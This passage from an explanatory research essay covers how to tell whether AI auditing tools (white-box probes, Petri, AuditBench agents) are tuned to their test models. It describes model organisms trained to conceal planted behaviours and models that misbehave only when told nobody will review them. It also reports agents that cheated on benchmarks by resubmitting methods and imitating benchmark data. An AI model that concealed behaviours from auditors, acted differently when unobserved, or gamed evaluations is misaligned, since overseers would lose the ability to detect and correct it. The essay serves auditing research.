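Single results can also change noticeably when researchers repeat an experiment. In an earlier version of the paper, the agent with the sparse autoencoder identified opposition to AI regulation in 3 of 16 runs on one document-trained model, compared with 8 of 16 in the revised version. The revision corrected a fault that affected only models with KTO concealment, so this model presumably stayed the same. If nothing else changed, chance would produce a difference this large about 14% of the time.

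### When success rates are near the floor

An agent that succeeds in only 10% of runs can't lose more than 10 points, however much harder the models become. A stronger tool can lose more, which may make it look tuned. If the agent falls from 10% to 4% and the tool from 50% to 27%, the tool loses 17 points more than the agent.

Comparing odds leads to a different conclusion. The agent's odds of success fall from 0.111 to 0.042 and the tool's fall from 1 to 0.37, both by a factor of 2.7. On this scale, the new suite is harder by the same amount for both, so the added difficulty accounts for the tool's entire drop without any tuning.

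The original example can be recalculated in the same way, using logarithms of the odds:

[ln(60/40) − ln(38/62)] − [ln(40/60) − ln(30/70)] ≈ 0.45

If the tool's odds had fallen by the same factor as the agent's, it would have scored 49% on the new suite instead of 38%. That leaves 11 points unexplained, which is close to the earlier figure because none of the rates is near 0% or 100%.

Neither scale is always right, because nobody knows how difficulty combines with a tool's strength. If the two disagree, the safest remedy is to compare the tools on models where each succeeds between about 20% and 80% of the time.

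### AuditBench's white-box tools

AuditBench may contain a case of tuning. It used 12 development models, all with SFT concealment, to choose settings for several white-box tools. The table compares the agent's average success rate with the five white-box tools to its rate with prompting alone.

| Recipe | In the development set? | White-box tools compared with prompting |
|---|---|---:|
| Documents, SFT concealment | Yes | 6.7 points higher (46.9% against 40.2%) |
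| Conversations, SFT concealment | Yes | Within 1 point |
| The two recipes with KTO concealment | No | 3.5 and 3.8 points lower |

On document-trained models, switching the concealment training from SFT to KTO therefore lowered scores by about 10 points more for the white-box tools than for plain prompting. A floor effect can't explain this, because it could erase a tool's lead over prompting but couldn't make the tool score lower than prompting.

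Tuning could explain it. The logit lens tool, for example, shows the agent only the places in a text where the model's intermediate prediction differs from its final one by more than a threshold. The builders tried 15 thresholds and kept the one that worked best on the development models. KTO training may change the size of these differences, and the chosen threshold would then discard useful evidence or let through too much noise.

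Harder test models could explain it equally well. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in the post announcing the suite that KTO reduced confession rates to about 2% in document-trained models and 1% in transcript-trained ones. Most of the white-box tools read activations while the model processes general questions about its goals and habits. If a model has learned not to mention its behaviour when asked such questions, its activations may also contain less information about that behaviour.

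Under either explanation, the tools could do worse than prompting alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that on the hardest models the extra tools supply little useful evidence and distract the agent from questions that would have worked.

The second row of the table is evidence against tuning as the whole explanation. Half of the development models used to choose the tools' settings had learned from conversations, yet white-box tools gained almost nothing on models trained with that recipe. The gain on document-trained models may depend more on the traces that document training leaves. If so, the loss elsewhere is mostly a recipe gap.

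The individual behaviours could provide a better test. If the builders had tuned the tools to particular behaviours, the gain should be concentrated in the six they used for development. Sheshadri and colleagues plot a result for every model but give exact counts for only a few, and those point in both directions:

- On the document-trained model that opposes AI regulation, which was in the development set, the sparse autoencoder added 7 successes in 16 runs and activation oracles added 13. These two results alone contribute 1.8 of the 6.7 points in the table's first row.
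- None of the white-box tools helped with the habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, which was not used in development.
- Activation oracles beat plain prompting on 8 of the 14 behaviours. At least two of those must have been outside the development set, so the gain was not confined to behaviours the builders had worked on.

Chance could also explain the 10-point difference between recipes. The recipes share the same 14 behaviours, so the comparison is more precise than one between two separate suites. But the difference still has a standard error of about 5 to 8 points if uplift varies as much as assumed above and has a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 between recipes.

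A small experiment could help separate tuning from difficulty. Researchers could choose the settings again using KTO models with half of the behaviours, then run the agent on KTO models with the other half. If the white-box tools now beat prompting, the old settings were the problem. If no setting helps, the models are probably harder for these tools. Keeping the halves separate prevents a lucky choice of setting from looking like an improvement.

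### Following the gap through development

Builders who have kept old versions of a tool can run them all on a held-out suite after development ends. In this invented example, the final version has the same scores as the tool at the start of this section.

| Version | Old suite | Held-out suite | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 42% | 32% | 10 points |
| 5 | 50% | 37% | 13 points |
| 10 | 56% | 39% | 17 points |
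| 20 | 60% | 38% | 22 points |

The gap between the scores on the old suite and the held-out models grew by 12 points as the builders worked. If the held-out models were simply harder, the gap would probably have been large from the beginning. The last ten versions raised the old-suite score by 4 points but didn't raise the held-out score, so the builders should have stopped earlier.

A growing gap does not prove tuning, because better tools start from higher scores and so may lose more points on harder models. Suppose the held-out suite includes some models that no version can solve, so every version keeps 76% of its score. Version 1 would then fall from 42% to 32% and version 20 from 60% to 46%, and the gap would grow from 10 to 14 points without any tuning. The change in the gap is also uncertain by about 8 points on suites of 14 behaviours, even if successive versions mostly succeed on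 the same behaviours.

The closest real example is Chen and colleagues' experiment with AI agents that developed training methods. As the agents raised their scores on their target benchmarks, scores in Petri audits also improved. The agents weren't optimising for Petri, so this is good evidence that their progress was not just tuning.

Rounds of development are hard to count. The researchers monitored 1,601 of the agents' attempts and excluded 2.4% for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck, and others had built training data to imitate the benchmark. A log of named versions would miss the resubmissions, although each one could raise the best score by chance.

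### Baselines that use only the shortcut

Another approach is to find out how well someone could do using nothing but a suspected shortcut. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, did this for TruthfulQA, a benchmark in which a model chooses between a true answer and a common misconception. They described each answer with six superficial features:

- the number of negative words
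- whether it opens with a negative
- how often it hedges
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- how much its vocabulary repeats

They then trained a simple classifier on these features and tested it on pairs of answers not used in training. Without access to the questions, it was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The count of negative words mattered most, and removing it lowered accuracy to 62.5%.

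The researchers applied the same test to 13 other benchmarks. The worst was HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise invented answers. Its invented answers averaged 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its correct ones, and the features distinguished a random invented answer from a random correct one about 97% of the time. On two other benchmarks, the features were almost useless.

The equivalent in auditing would be an agent that receives only the suspected trace, such as a list of words decoded from activations on unrelated text, and can't question the model. If this agent succeeds in 45% of runs and the full tool in 60%, most of the tool's score could come from the trace. This wouldn't prove that the tool relies on the trace, since it might reach the same answers from better evidence. Checking whether the two succeed on the same models would help.

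Shortcut baselines can also mislead because some shortcuts are partly legitimate. Namjoo and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions concern misconceptions, so the true answer is often a denial. A weak baseline may also miss a shortcut that a stronger one would find. Namjoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small language model trained only on the answers reached 83% on TruthfulQA without access to the questions. But some of that score could come from factual information in the model rather than from a shortcut.

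### Removing the suspected artefact

Researchers who suspect a particular artefact can remove it and see whether the tool still works. Namjoo and colleagues did this by discarding questions. They repeatedly removed the pair of answers that most reinforced the superficial differences, then retrained the classifier. At the end, they restored any pairs that didn't bring the problem back. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, and the six features could barely distinguish their true answers from the false ones.

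Discarding 40% of a suite with 14 behaviours would leave only eight or nine, so changing the models makes more sense for auditing. Researchers could rename the fictional assistant, mix ordinary text into the training data or cancel the telltale direction in the activations, then rerun both the tool and the reference agent. If the tool falls from 60% to 45% while the agent stays at 40%, the tool's uplift has shrunk from 20 points to 5, so three quarters of it depended on the artefact.

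This reasoning works only if the planted behaviour is as strong as before, and Minder and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary text can weaken it. A useful control is to make a comparable change that shouldn't matter, such as cancelling a random direction of the same size. If the tool does just as badly after that, the researchers have probably only damaged the model.

Even if a tool still works after one artefact is removed, it may depend on another that nobody has thought of.

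### Reading the model or reading its behaviour

White-box tools are supposed to work even when a model's behaviour reveals nothing. But if a test model shows its planted behaviour openly, a white-box tool may succeed only because the activations reflect what the model is visibly doing. The tool would then score lower on models that behave well when examined, and the drop could be mistaken for a sign of tuning.

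To rule this out, researchers need pairs of models that they can't tell apart with behavioural tests. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five such pairs. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions said nobody would review its answers, for example by ignoring obvious dangers in the user's plans. The other learned from the same prompts but always behaved well. The researchers tried ten ways of getting each model to reveal the behaviour, and the two models in a pair revealed it at indistinguishable rates.

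Their own method briefly trains a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, while allowing only a small fraction of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more easily. They measure this with

R = score after training a fraction of the weights ÷ score after training all of them

When 5% of the weights were trained, the misbehaving model in every pair learned the behaviour faster than its partner. When all the weights were trained, both models learned it and the difference disappeared.

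This is fairly good evidence that the method detects something the ten behavioural tests missed. But those tests only tried to make the models talk about the behaviour, and none included the instruction that triggers it, which would have exposed the misbehaving models immediately. A stricter check would give a second agent all the text the model read and wrote while the tool was examining it, but not the activations. If that agent does as well as the tool, the activations added nothing.

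A white-box tool could pass even this check and still be tuned to its test models, because it might be detecting traces of narrow training rather than the behaviour itself.

### Clean models and false alarms

A tool that flags every model will catch every planted behaviour. Researchers can detect this by including models with nothing planted in them, but they need more than a few. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, the human researcher flagged neither of the two harmless models. With only two models, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Researchers would need about 30 clean models with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 10%.

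Even a 10% false-positive rate could make most of a tool's flags wrong. If one model in 20 is bad, and a tool catches 80% of bad models but also flags 10% of good ones, only about 30% of the models it flags will be bad.

Clean models would also help interpret AuditBench's ten-guess rule. Someone could run the agent on the original Llama model and compare its guesses with all 14 planted behaviours. If the agent named flattery in 30% of those runs, a 30% success rate on the flattery models would be little evidence that it had detected the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that honesty steering often makes a model admit to misalignment it doesn't have, and the same test would expose this problem.

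The choice of clean model matters because an original model has no traces of narrow training, so a tool that detects only those traces will correctly not flag it. Kane and colleagues' five partner models are better controls because they had been through similar training. For the AuditBench models, however, the researchers used an unaltered Qwen model as the comparison, so some of the difference they found could come from extra training of any kind. A comparison with a harmless model made with AuditBench's recipe would show how much.

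No released model is completely free of faults, so an apparent false alarm may point to a real one. Someone has to investigate it before counting it against the tool.

### Which models the researchers discarded

Researchers often drop test models that did not turn out as planned, and this can change a tool's score as much as tuning does. Before trying their method on AuditBench, Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the suite's Qwen models. They kept a model only if it showed its intended behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and if the 95% interval for how much more often it did so than the unaltered Qwen model lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed, and the method worked on all seven.

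The researchers had published their screening criteria in advance, so they couldn't have picked the models on which their method did best. The screening was also reasonable for their purpose, because a model that lacks its supposed behaviour can't be used to test a tool. But it favours models with strong behaviours, which are probably easier for most tools to detect. The six models that failed the screening included one with a secret loyalty to Russia and one with a habit of subtle self-promotion, and subtle behaviours like these are among those an auditor most needs help with.

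If the method had failed on all six, its success rate would have been 54% instead of 100%. Even for the kind of model that passed, seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate as low as 65%.

Screening can also hide tuning. Suppose a tool scored 60% on an old, unscreened suite. A new suite has equal numbers of strong and subtle behaviours, and the tool finds 60% of the strong ones and 20% of the subtle ones, so it scores 40% overall. If the researchers discard the models with subtle behaviours, the tool scores 60% on the new suite, and its performance seems not to have dropped.

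Researchers can also screen in the opposite direction. Szablewski and colleagues left out models whose behaviour was too obvious, which would tend to make a suite harder. The best protection is to apply the same screening rule to both suites and publish results for the discarded models separately.

### Faults that nobody planted

The most direct way to test whether a tool depends on planted behaviours is to use it on real models. Anthropic reports that methods from the 2025 auditing game influenced its later audits of production models. It also already uses agents it had tested on model organisms to help audit frontier models such as Claude 4.

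In later work on harmful actions by AI agents, Anthropic researchers thought of situations in which a failure could do harm, across a wide range of simulated workplaces and other settings. They used Petri to run target models through these situations, followed up by hand, and found concerning behaviour.

You would not have predicted this from Petri's record on AuditBench. The agent succeeded in 30.9% of runs with Petri's summaries, compared with 35.5% by prompting alone. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that Petri's standard instructions focus on opportunities for sabotage, which the suite's behaviours mostly don't involve. So results on a suite can also understate how well a tool works. However, researchers chose the situations in Anthropic's later work, so they deserve some of the credit for the finds.

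Kane and colleagues tested their method on two released models with known faults. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. When the researchers trained 15% to 25% of the adapter's weights on examples of distress, Gemma expressed about as much distress as it did when they trained all the weights, while two other models did not. A version of Qwen 3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for these false claims, but zero for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs.

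This is better evidence than another suite of model organisms could provide, because nobody trained either model to have its fault for a test. But other researchers had already discovered both faults, and the method needs examples of a behaviour before it can look for it, so it confirmed what people suspected and found nothing new. The Qwen comparison is also weaker because a model may learn to make false claims about code more easily than to insult people, whether or not it already makes them. To rule this out, someone would have to train a model without the fault on the same three behaviours. Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

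Every find of this kind shows that a tool can detect some faults that nobody planted. It doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many faults the tool missed. Ten confirmed faults could be ten out of 12 or ten out of 500. The finds also don't show that a new version is better than the old one, unless both versions examined the same models with the same effort.

Auditors could roughly estimate how many faults their tools miss by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two tools that work in different ways examine the same model. One finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and six appear on both lists. The second tool found six of the first tool's 20 faults, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the faults, the total is about 50. Together the tools found 29, so about 21 remain. The true number is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for one tool to find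 is often hard for the other too.
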